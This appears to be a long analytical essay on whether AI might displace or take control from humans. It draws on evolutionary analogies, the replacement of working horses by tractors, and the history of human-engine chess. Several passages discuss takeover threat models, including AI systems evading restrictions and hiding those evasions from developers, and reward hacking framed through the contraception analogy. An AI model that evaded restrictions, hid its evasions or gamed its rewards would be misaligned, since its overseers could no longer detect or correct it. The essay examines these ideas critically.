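1.325 × 10³⁷ ÷ 5 × 10²¹ = 2.65 × 10¹⁵

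If digital storage grows by a fraction g each year, it closes this gap after

t = ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Gillings and his colleagues assumed annual growth of 30 to 38 percent and estimated that parity would come in about 110 years. That estimate holds only at 38 percent, which puts parity around 2124. At 30 percent, parity would take 135 years and come around 2149. Either case requires a little over 51 more doublings. Even if engineers could store each bit in a single atom, the hardware would need about five billion tonnes of silicon, so growth may well level off long before parity.

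The paper's abstract describes digital information as having "reached a similar magnitude to information in the biosphere", but by the paper's own figures it is more than a quadrillion times smaller. Digital storage did hold about 500 times as much information as the genomes of all living people, counting one copy per person.

The result depends heavily on how one counts copies. One person's genome, counted once, holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits. In a passage quoted in *Our Cyborg Future*, Hilbert and a colleague, Priscila López, estimate that all the DNA in a human adult holds roughly 10²³ bits, about eight trillion times more, because nearly every cell has its own copy. The estimate for the whole biosphere and the digital total also count every copy, so a film saved on a million phones counts a million times.

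Even a perfect count of information would not measure control. The largest plant genome that Gillings and his colleagues mention has about 40 times as many base pairs as the human one, but this does not give the plant more control than humans have. A thermostat setting of a few bits determines whether a boiler runs, while years of security footage can affect nothing. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) compares the biosphere and technosphere by how much information they transmit per second, which at least measures activity. But by that measure, a single streamed film would still count for far more than an order to launch a missile. Finding out who is in control requires knowing which information leads to which actions, and who can change that information.

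### Genetic takeover

In *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982), the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith described how one carrier of heredity might completely replace another. He suggested that the first genes were clay crystals. A growing crystal can repeat the irregularities of the layer beneath it, and when it breaks, the pieces can seed new crystals with the same pattern. Patterns that helped a clay form and spread would have become more common. Some clays might have helped produce organic molecules that were useful to them. Eventually some of these molecules could copy themselves, and life continued without the clay.

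Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). Genes produced brains, brains produced culture, and culture is now producing machines. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, build and improve themselves without help, culture can continue without human bodies or genes. He welcomed this prospect and thought of the machines as humanity's descendants.

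The important threshold in this analogy is the point at which machines can do everything their own reproduction requires, including mining, generating power and building chip factories as well as copying software. Until then, machines depend on people. Even a program that copies itself onto a thousand computers depends on the people who make and run them.

But the analogy is weak evidence that such takeovers happen. Chemists have not found a clay that evolves as Cairns-Smith proposed. There is much better evidence that DNA replaced RNA, but RNA kept many of its functions. Cells still copy their genes into RNA before making proteins, and the part of the cell that assembles proteins is built largely of RNA. The clay story also has little to do with losing control, because the clay never directed the molecules and only became unnecessary.

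### Selection among AI systems

Moravec's account does not explain why machines would stop serving people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety offered an explanation based on competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy the ones that succeed.

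Hendrycks added that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. He also argued that selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and armies that hold back for safety lose to rivals that do not. He imagined one firm that instructs its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will tend to do better. Millions or billions of AI generations could also pass within a human lifetime.

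The conditions are easy to meet, and they do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks cited an equation by George Price that separates selection from everything else that changes a population:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is how strongly each system has some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers changes between one version and the next, including those that engineers make on purpose.

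Suppose half of all AI systems evade human restrictions, and the evasive systems leave 10 percent more successors than the rest. With no other changes, their share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent in one generation. If developers find and repair one in ten of the evasive successors before release, the share instead falls to 47.1 percent, and it keeps falling in later generations. So evasion can become rarer even if competition favours it in every generation, as long as people find and correct enough of it.

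People do much of the selecting, as with Butler's machines. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compared AI development to domestication, which can favour docility. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another. Hendrycks's own example of Google's Chrome browser displacing Internet Explorer fits domestication well. Chrome spread because people preferred it, and its success did not make browsers harder to close.

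Current AI may not form the kind of population the argument requires. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) observes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that large language models persist through retraining and updates without reproducing independently. Improvements made to one version go straight into the next, which is closer to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits than to Darwin's selection among random variants. Hendrycks would still count this as evolution, since his second condition requires only that versions resemble each other. But engineers would then strongly influence what evolves, because they decide what to keep.

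Hendrycks's best reply is that developers select for what they can see. A system that only appears useful spreads as well as one that is useful, at least until somebody discovers the difference. In the example above, if a system learned to hide its evasions, the rate of repair would fall and evasion would start to spread again. He also conceded that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and so thwart natural selection. His argument therefore depends on how well people can inspect AI systems and how far rival developers can agree on restraint, neither of which can be determined from evolutionary theory.

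### Is there a trend toward complexity?

The substrate argument also relies on a broader impression that life has a direction, from simple to complex. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued against this in *Full House* (1996). Life began close to the minimum complexity that a living thing can have, so it had far more room to become complex than to become simpler. Even if lineages became simpler as often as they became more complex, some would move far from the minimum, and the greatest complexity reached so far would keep rising. Most life would stay near the minimum, and bacteria are still the most common form of life on Earth.

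A simple model shows how this works. Many lineages start at zero complexity, and each turn every lineage moves one step up or down with equal probability, except that none can go below zero. After 100 turns the average lineage is seven or eight steps up, and after 10,000 turns it is about 79. The most complex lineages are much higher, but zero is still the most common position.

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, worked out how to tell this kind of spread from a real push toward complexity. With a push, the minimum should rise along with the maximum, and descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors. He tested this in a 1993 study of mammal backbones, counting a backbone as more complex the more its vertebrae differed from one another. He found no general tendency for complexity to increase from ancestors to descendants.

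Other measurements give different results. Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills reported in 2008 that the limbs of crustaceans had become more specialised in many separate lineages, which does look like a push. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon later argued that parts tend to become more different from each other unless selection prevents it. Differences between vertebrae, specialisation of limbs and levels of organisation are separate traits, and none of them is intelligence.

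Gould's argument defeats the claim that evolution was heading toward brains and then computers. It has less force against forecasts about AI, because developers deliberately spend enormous sums to make their systems more capable, while biologists have trouble finding a similar push toward complexity in the fossil record. But the success of bacteria shows that simpler things can last for billions of years alongside more complex ones without being able to direct them.

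### Mitochondria and contraception

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. Almost all complex organisms still have mitochondria, but these have lost most of their original genes. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Many of the lost genes moved to the nucleus, which now regulates most of what mitochondria do.

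Genes moved from mitochondria to the nucleus, rather than the reverse, largely because a cell has many mitochondria but usually only one nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks up, the cell survives and bits of the mitochondrion's DNA may end up in the nucleus, but if the nucleus broke up, the cell would die. Once the nucleus had a working copy of a gene, mitochondria could lose theirs without harm. Control could shift this way without either partner being more intelligent than the other.

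This example counts against the idea that newcomers take over. Rainey notes that the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, so the host kept control and the bacterium that moved in lost its independence. If AI is the newcomer in human society, people are in the host's position. Rainey concludes that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee control to either side, and that it could go to whichever partner is best placed to coordinate the whole. The history may also be more complicated than a merger of two microbes. A study in *Nature*, described in Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells*, found that at least two other kinds of bacteria contributed.

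Contraception is a different sort of case because it depended on human intelligence. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, used it to explain why controlling a cleverer creation looks so hard. Natural selection made sex pleasurable, which led our ancestors to reproduce. Humans then invented contraception, which let them have the pleasure without the children. A superintelligent machine might get around our purposes in the same way.

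Natural selection has no purposes, and it is a much worse supervisor than a person because it cannot inspect a brain, foresee an invention or recall a faulty design. It still operates despite contraception. If some people inherit dispositions that lead them to have more children even when contraception is available, those dispositions will become more common. But that correction takes many generations, while a new contraceptive can spread in a few years. Wiener worried about this same mismatch between the speed of an action and the speed of its correction.

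The parallel with AI is closest in training. Natural selection favoured a feeling that usually led to children, and developers reward behaviour that usually reflects what they want. In both cases, a capable enough agent may find a way to get the reward without the result that usually comes with it. Developers can watch for this, but they can change the training in response only if they notice it.

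Agar himself thought people would solve the problem. He expected machines to become capable of planning and acting only gradually, which would give developers time to make them friendly. His example was IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there, and somebody switched it off after the game. AI agents can now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, so the gap between answering questions and acting has narrowed a great deal in ten years. It narrowed in steps, as Agar expected, but gradual progress helps only if developers use the time to make the machines friendly.

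Butler hoped that machines would treat us well because they needed us, but being needed does not keep something in control, even if it may keep it in existence. A human cell depends on its mitochondria, yet the nucleus regulates them. People also act against what their genes evolved to do, even though no human brain develops without genes.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

Some biologists think a merger is more likely than a replacement. Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, meaning that natural selection would act on them as a unit. Humans could provide energy and reproduction while AI served as the centre for information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). People would then have roughly the position that mitochondria have in cells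 now. The institute calls the idea speculative. Hochberg described such a change as not "necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole can be very bad for its parts, just as a healthy body kills cells it no longer needs.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that for humans and AI to evolve into a single individual, children would have to inherit the relationship between their parents and AI. Heavy use of AI would not be enough. He imagined a society in which each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Families would then differ in their combinations of people and AI, and the more successful combinations would leave more descendants.

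The way people use AI today is far from this. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so the AI differs little between families. Companies also replace their models every few months, while a human generation lasts 25 years or more, so the parents' model disappears long before their child grows up. Even if such an individual did appear, it would not necessarily have a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats what would give it one as a separate question.

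A merger seems more likely to begin in businesses. They compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if it stored a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a form that could be copied. The copy could be set up elsewhere with new staff, and competition would favour the combinations of AI and staff that spread best. Such firms would tend to hire and keep people who followed the AI's routines. Those people would still be necessary, and some might be well paid, but they would have little say in what the firm was for.

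## Horses and engines, 1840 to 1960

The replacement of working horses by engines is well documented, unlike Cairns-Smith's clay genes, which are hypothetical. Butler thought people would one day be to machines what horses were to people. Horses were still indispensable when he wrote, but within a century engines had replaced nearly all of them. Economists now disagree about whether AI could replace human workers in the same way.

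### Canals and railways

For most of the nineteenth century, the number of American horses grew as machines improved. Over eighty years of canals, railways and steam engines, it rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920 (Albrecht, 2026, *You are not a horse*). The human population grew about as fast, so there was roughly one horse for every four people in both years. *The Horse And His Master Part 2* calculates from the census that there was one for every 3.6 people in 1900.

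A horse can tow about fifty times as much on a canal as it can pull in a cart. If the amount of freight had stayed the same, the canals would have put nearly all the carthorses along their routes out of work. But transport became so cheap that people sent far more goods.

Railways replaced horses on long journeys. Before the line between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between the two cities, and by 1833 only one was left. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the historian Matthew Lowenstein argues that this short-distance work for horses more than made up for the long-distance work they lost. In economists' terms, the railway substituted for horses on long routes but complemented them on short ones, where it raised the value of their work.

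American horses also became 50 percent more powerful in the mid-nineteenth century, the historian Robert Suits says in Bunk's *What Extremely Muscular Horses Teach Us About Climate Change*. Anyone who predicted in 1830 that horses would be replaced would not have lived to see it happen. Some people later expected the bicycle to replace them.

### The petrol engine

The petrol engine could eventually do all of the horse's work, including any new hauling that a growing economy required, but only after decades of engineering. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the first petrol tractors as huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses.

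Engineers gradually removed the remaining reasons for keeping horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could work among row crops, and it could also power the implements it towed. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

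Many farms used both horses and tractors for years. In 1940, 53 percent of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 percent had both, and fewer than 5 percent had only tractors. The remaining 24 percent had neither, and many probably hired a neighbour or contractor with a tractor. In 1954, one farm in five still had both.

Feeding horses also took a lot of land, about three acres of cropland a year for each farm horse. At the peak in 1915, horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres, including about 14 million acres for animals kept off farms, such as in cities and mines. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, so an owner who kept an idle horse gave up three acres of crops he could have sold.

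### How many horses disappeared?

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, repopularized the horse as a warning about AI in his essay *Horses* (2025). He wrote that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Other accounts put the fall at about 70 percent by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. Part of the difference is that Jones's chart shows horses per person, and the human population was growing.

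The table compares the 1918 peak of 26.7 million farm horses and mules, as reported by Olmstead and Rhode, with later farm census counts from USDA's *Horses and Mules*. The last column adjusts for US population growth.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Fall since 1918 | Fall per person since 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 | – | – |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 71% | 81% |
| 1954 | 4.1 | 84% | 90% |
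| 1959 | 3.0 | 89% | 94% |

So 90 percent is a fair figure per person for 1918 to 1954. Between 1930 and 1950, however, the pulling power of farm animals fell by 53 percent in Olmstead and Rhode's estimates, or about 62 percent per person. This matters for Jones's conclusion because he hopes that people will get the two decades he believes horses had, when horses had nearly four.

### Was the change sudden?

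Jones also claims that engines improved steadily, by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Zhao explains how both could be true in *step changes from steady progress*. Something that improves steadily against a fixed standard loses nearly every comparison for a long time, then wins nearly every one soon after it draws level.

Suppose engines improve by 20 percent a decade relative to horses, and a farmer buys whichever is better. Forty years before engines match horses, they are about half as good. Ten years before, they are still 17 percent worse, and he has bought none. Ten years after, they are 20 percent better, and he buys only engines.

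The steady improvement is plausible for tractors. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, the economists Manuelli and Seshadri used prices and technical features to estimate that average tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, an increase of a little over 20 percent a decade.

Tractors came to match horses gradually. They could match them at ploughing long before they could at weeding, and they suited large farms before small ones. In 1920, 8.4 percent of farms on the northern plains had a tractor, compared with 0.5 percent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Tractors' share of American farm power rose fairly smoothly, from 11 percent in 1920 to 40 percent in 1930, 65 percent in 1940, 88 percent in 1950 and 97 percent in 1960.

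Horse breeding declined suddenly. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the price fell relative to the cost, breeders produced fewer foals. By the mid-1920s, the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed studs as ten years earlier. Horses then made up only 15 to 30 percent of the power farmers were adding, although they still did most of the work.

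The horses already alive kept working, so the population aged. The average horse or mule was about 9 years old in 1923 and more than 12 in 1935. Few were slaughtered at first. In 1940 federally inspected plants killed only 6 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms, and that share later peaked at less than half. In 1925 the working population was declining slowly, but the number of foals already showed that breeders expected no future for working horses.

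### Why it took forty years

Many economists thought farmers had been slow to buy tractors. Olmstead and Rhode blamed the limits of the early machines, but also the market for horses. As tractors spread, horses and feed became cheaper, which gave farmers a reason to keep using horses. By 1925 horse prices in the four southern states had halved in five years, although barely 1 percent of farms there had a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to the South.

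Manuelli and Seshadri put more weight on wages. Horses needed more human labour than tractors to do the same work, so high wages favoured tractors. Real farm wages hardly changed from 1910 to 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Manuelli and Seshadri modelled farmers as always choosing the cheapest combination of horses, tractors and workers, and found that these wages and improvements in tractors were enough to reproduce how slowly tractors actually spread.

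They then held one factor constant at a time. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model had about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it had far too few in every decade. Holding horse prices constant made hardly any difference, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. The small effect of horse prices counts against part of Olmstead and Rhode's explanation.

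The model fits the history well, but the test is not very demanding because Manuelli and Seshadri adjusted general farm productivity to make output match the record, and estimated how easily tractors could replace horses from the same period they were trying to explain. After 1940, horses disappeared more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because farmers were fond of their old animals.

### Predicting a replacement

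In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric proposed a simple formula for how one technology replaces another. Let f be the new technology's share of the work. They assumed that f grows in proportion both to the share already won and to the share still left to win:

df/dt = kf(1 − f)

The solution is an S-curve:

f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

t₀ is the year the new technology reaches half the total, and k measures the speed of the change. The left side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's, and it grows exponentially, so two early measurements are enough to predict the rest of the change.

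Take the tractor's share of farm power. In 1920 it was 10.8 percent, so the ratio was 0.108 ÷ 0.892 = 0.121. In 1930 it was 40 percent, and the ratio was 0.667, about 5.5 times as high. This gives

k = ln(5.5) ÷ 10 = 0.17 per year

At 90 percent the ratio is 9, which is 13.5 times its 1930 value. That increase should take ln(13.5) ÷ 0.17, or about 15 years, so the formula predicts 90 percent in 1945. The actual date was about 1952, and the Depression explains much of the delay because it made farm labour cheap while real tractor prices rose. A seven-year error is quite good for a forecast based on two numbers.

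The same method is much less accurate for the share of farms with a tractor than for the share of farm power. Tractors were on 3.6 percent of farms in 1920 and 13.5 percent in 1930, from which the method predicts 90 percent by 1958. The actual share was 72 percent in 1959 and 81 percent in 1969. The formula assumes that a new technology will eventually reach 100 percent, but some farms never needed a tractor of their own.

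It also assumes that relative costs keep favouring the new technology. Manuelli and Seshadri mention that nuclear power supplied just under 4 percent of American electricity in 1971 and 11 percent in 1980. Extending that trend gives about 90 percent by 2015. Instead, the share stopped at around 20 percent, after oil became cheaper and the costs of nuclear waste rose.

Above all, the formula cannot show whether a technology is a general substitute. A forecaster who applied it to long-distance travel in the 1830s could have correctly predicted the end of the stagecoach but wrongly concluded that horses would disappear too.

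### One horse and one tractor

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better than people at everything, its lead is larger in some tasks than in others, so people can specialise where its lead is smallest. Horses had a comparative advantage too, and a small example shows why engines replaced them anyway.

Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 2 acres or haul 10 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 12 acres or haul 120 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But the horse gives up only 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough.

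The farmer has 6 acres to plough and can sell haulage at 5 cents a ton-mile. With the tractor alone, he ploughs for half the day and hauls 60 ton-miles in the other half, earning $3.00. If the horse ploughs 2 of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 80 ton-miles and he earns $4.00. The horse adds $1.00 a day to his earnings, so he keeps it if its upkeep is 60 cents a day.

Now suppose that trucks lower the price of haulage to 2 cents a ton-mile. The horse still has its comparative advantage and still frees the tractor to haul 20 extra ton-miles, but these are now worth only 40 cents. The horse costs 60 cents to keep, so the farmer gets rid of it.

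Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but does not guarantee that the job is worth the cost of a horse.

A rise in upkeep has the same effect, which is why cheap feed was not enough to keep horses in work. In 1944 American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules, and fast-rising wages were making those hours more expensive. For human workers, the equivalent of upkeep is what a person needs to live on, and a wage can fall below that while staying above zero.

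### Are people in the same position?

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that human labour would follow horse labour, first becoming less important and then disappearing from production. The usual objection is that the amount of work is not fixed, so people who lose one job can find another. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee observed that someone in the early 1900s could have said the same about horses, with decades of evidence in support.

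Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute has the same advantage in every task. To be one, an AI system that does the work of ten programmers must also be able to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a degree are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

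The history of the tractor weakens this argument. For thirty years tractors were much better than horses at some jobs and useless at others. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between the two, meaning that a 1 percent change in their relative cost changed the ratio in which they were used by about 5.5 percent. That is high, but perfect substitutes would have an infinite elasticity. Horses still lost nearly all their work, because engineers kept working on the tasks that tractors could not yet do.

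Tabarrok's stronger argument is that people can use new technology themselves. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had eliminated the work of about 1.7 million farm workers. Those people could learn other trades, and the farmers who remained could drive tractors, which no horse could do. But technology had helped horses too, for as long as it still required their labor. Canals, for example, multiplied the load each horse could move.

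Tabarrok concedes that AI could make the things people produce so cheap that wages fall even as people produce more. But he expects new technology and more capital to make workers more productive, and people to spend much of their extra income on goods and services that humans can produce. Albrecht, an economist, centres his case on this spending. He argues that demand for human labour would vanish only if none of the money anyone spent paid for human work at any stage of production.

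He then estimates a minimum. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and the other 15 percent goes on things such as elder care, surgery and live performance, in which at least 30 percent of the cost is human labour. Labour's share of all spending, S, is then

S ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or at least 4.5 percent. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as firm as the two percentages he chose. If 5 percent of spending went on such services and labour made up a tenth of their cost, the bound would be 0.5 percent.

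Even if labour's share of income became small, wages could still be good if total income grew enough. If labour receives about 60 percent of income today and its share fell to 4.5 percent, income would have to grow about 13-fold to keep total wages unchanged. This would take almost 90 years at 3 percent growth a year, and about 14 years at 20 percent.

Albrecht's account includes the best objection, from the economist Philip Trammell. As AI produces more kinds of goods, they compete with human services for people's money. They also compete for time, since somebody could spend the evening of a concert on something better that AI had made. Scarce things such as beachfront land compete for the same money, and investment in machines may absorb a growing part of income. Trammell compares this to Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soft drink market and now has less than a fifth, although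 plenty of people still like it. If the human-intensive 15 percent shrank in the same proportion, Albrecht's bound would fall from 4.5 percent to below 1.8 percent.

Albrecht replies that this erosion would have to happen in every kind of human service at once. As evidence that it will not, he cites research finding that most of the historical shift in spending towards services came from rising incomes rather than changing prices. That evidence comes from economies in which only people could provide most services, so it can't show what consumers will do once they can choose between people and machines.

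Zero is also a strange threshold for Albrecht's test, because a labour market in which people fared as horses did could still pass. The United States still had about three million horses in 1960, and estimates for the early 2000s range from 3.7 million to 9.2 million, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. People keep nearly all of them for pleasure.

### Horses never had control

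Brynjolfsson and McAfee give a different reason to reject Leontief's comparison, which holds even if people cannot find work. Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote and revolt. A society could replace lost wages with income from capital, as Alaska does on a small scale by paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, which was $1,884 each in 2014. But the poorer half of the population usually owns about 5 percent of all wealth, so most people would depend on others agreeing to share.

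This difference limits what we can learn about control from horses. Horses were never more important to the American economy than in the 1910s. Being indispensable kept them numerous, but it gave them no power over their owners. They didn't even decide which of them would breed. In 1920 American farms had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions, and around half the states regulated breeding stallions. Breeders produced more horses when farmers wanted them, and stopped when farmers wanted tractors instead.

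Lowenstein uses the comparison to make a darker forecast about advanced AI with goals of its own. Many people liked horses, he points out, but not enough to set aside vast areas of land to feed them forever. An AI that did not specifically value people would have the same incentive to take the resources they live on. This is a reasonable account of what could happen if AI already controlled the land. But the history of the horse offers no example of owners losing land to their animals or machines, because the owners held it from the beginning.

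## Chess since 1997: human and engine together, engine alone, and games at odds

People can use machines that outperform them, and chess players have done so for almost thirty years. Their results help show how long a person can improve on the play of a stronger machine, and how large a head start makes up for being the weaker player.

### How engines passed the best players

In Hamburg in 1985, Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1996 he narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. IBM then doubled the machine's processing power, and Kasparov lost the rematch. He resigned the last game on 11 May 1997 in fewer than 20 moves, as Case recounts in *How To Become A Centaur*. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that in 2003 he could only tie his matches against two programs running on commercially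 available servers. By 2010 a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters.

Juul (2010), in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*, quotes Kasparov's view that matches between people and computers held little interest before 1994 or after 2004. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes Kasparov's later summary that decades of weak competition led to "a few years of struggle for supremacy" and then "game over". Jones claims that equivalence comes suddenly, and chess fits that claim rather better than tractors do.

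Players measure strength on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the average score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated D points below an opponent should score, per game,

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

The blogger titotal gives ratings of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, and 3549 for Stockfish 14, an engine (a program that plays chess), in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. With a difference of 696 points, Carlsen's expected score per game is E = 1 ÷ (1 + 55), or about 0.018, so he should score a little under two points in 100 games. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts the top engines above 3600 and Carlsen at 2833 by January 2025. The gap is only an estimate, because engines get their ratings mostly from playing each other and the formula is crude for very large differences.

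### Human and engine as partners

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, which he called Advanced Chess. In the first such event, in León, Spain, in 1998, he and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer beside them. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Both men could now check their tactics by computer, so Kasparov's superior calculation counted for much less.

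"Freestyle" tournaments then allowed any combination of people and computers. In the best-known, held online in 2005, Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions. Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes his conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

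One tournament is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially since nobody gave the same computers to teams with different processes, and the winners had three machines. A programmer can also automate the process if the skill lies in comparing several engines and spending more time where they disagree.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, made a broader comparison in 2013, in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, a newer engine, to evaluate every move in 850 performances by freestyle teams, from a series of eight tournaments held from 2005 to 2008, and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on two measures of average error size.

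The engines that did best on errors played in test matches with slower time limits than the freestyle events, so part of their lead may be due to extra thinking time. Agreement with Stockfish is also an imperfect measure of good play, since Regan's analyser rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) treats it as established that human-engine teams outperformed the best machines of 2005 to 2008. Regan's figures suggest that the teams were at least close to the machines, but don't clearly show that they were better.

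*What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), by the economist Tyler Cowen, lists what the human was adding to the engine. A person could steer the engine away from unpromising lines, notice where different engines disagreed and have them analyze those positions again, manage the clock, and prepare traps for an opposing engine with predictable openings. As engines improve, all of these get harder except making use of disagreements between engines. That eventually gets harder too, because the person has to look deeper to find a serious disagreement and then has more trouble knowing which engine to trust.

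How much a person could add to an engine depended on the time available. Cowen thought the best human-engine teams were still ahead of engines alone in 2008, in games with ninety minutes per player. By 2013, some players on a computer-chess forum believed that people no longer added anything at that speed but still helped with a day per move. In games of a minute or less, human help had been useless for years. At normal tournament speed, then, people may have stayed useful for eleven to sixteen years after Deep Blue's victory, though the sixteen-year figure rests on forum opinion.

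### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move and may use engines freely, so a human contribution should survive longest in their games. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) put the share of draws at around 98 percent in many tournaments. He was organising a 78-game tournament to test a new scoring system, which gives extra credit in a draw to the side that finishes with more material.

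The American Jon Edwards won the correspondence chess world championship that ended in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error in entering a move, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the event had only one ordinary win, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, which ended in a draw. He was proud of a 38-move manoeuvre in that game that forced his opponent to advance a pawn by one square, and he believed no computer would have found it.

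Draws can hide a small advantage. Suppose a team of one person and an engine plays the same engine alone, draws 98 percent of the games and wins the rest. The team scores 51 percent, a lead of only 7 Elo points. It would need about 250 games to win five, and a team with no advantage would still win all five decisive games by chance one time in 32. A team could also understand the game much better than its opponent and still draw, if the opponent already plays well enough not to lose.

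Correspondence tournaments can't show whether people still add anything to an engine, because there is a person on both sides of the board. A better test would match human-engine teams against unaided engines on equal hardware, over many games that start from unbalanced positions. Engine tournaments already use such positions to avoid too many draws. For now, the evidence that people help is mostly testimony from strong players, who describe choosing openings and making long-range plans. I am unsure whether they do help, but any contribution is certainly small when measured by results, and a mistyped move can wipe it out.

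### Playing Stockfish with extra pieces

Stronger players have long given weaker ones a head start by removing some of their own pieces, which is called playing at odds. In 2023 titotal, whose rating was roughly 1100, played Stockfish 14 at odds to find out how much extra material he needed to win. By the Elo formula, his chance in an even game was about one in 1.3 million.

With an extra queen he lost only one game in ten. With two extra bishops he won about half. With an extra rook he lost about 20 games before he drew one and needed another 30 to win one, and with an extra knight his games were hopeless.

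He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 percent. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the count is 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helps less at first because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late.

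Robert Miles had compared humanity's chances against a superhuman AI to an amateur's against a grandmaster. In reply, titotal argued that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that people might have an enormous advantage in resources, including the power supply and the world's armies, if they discovered a hostile AI early.

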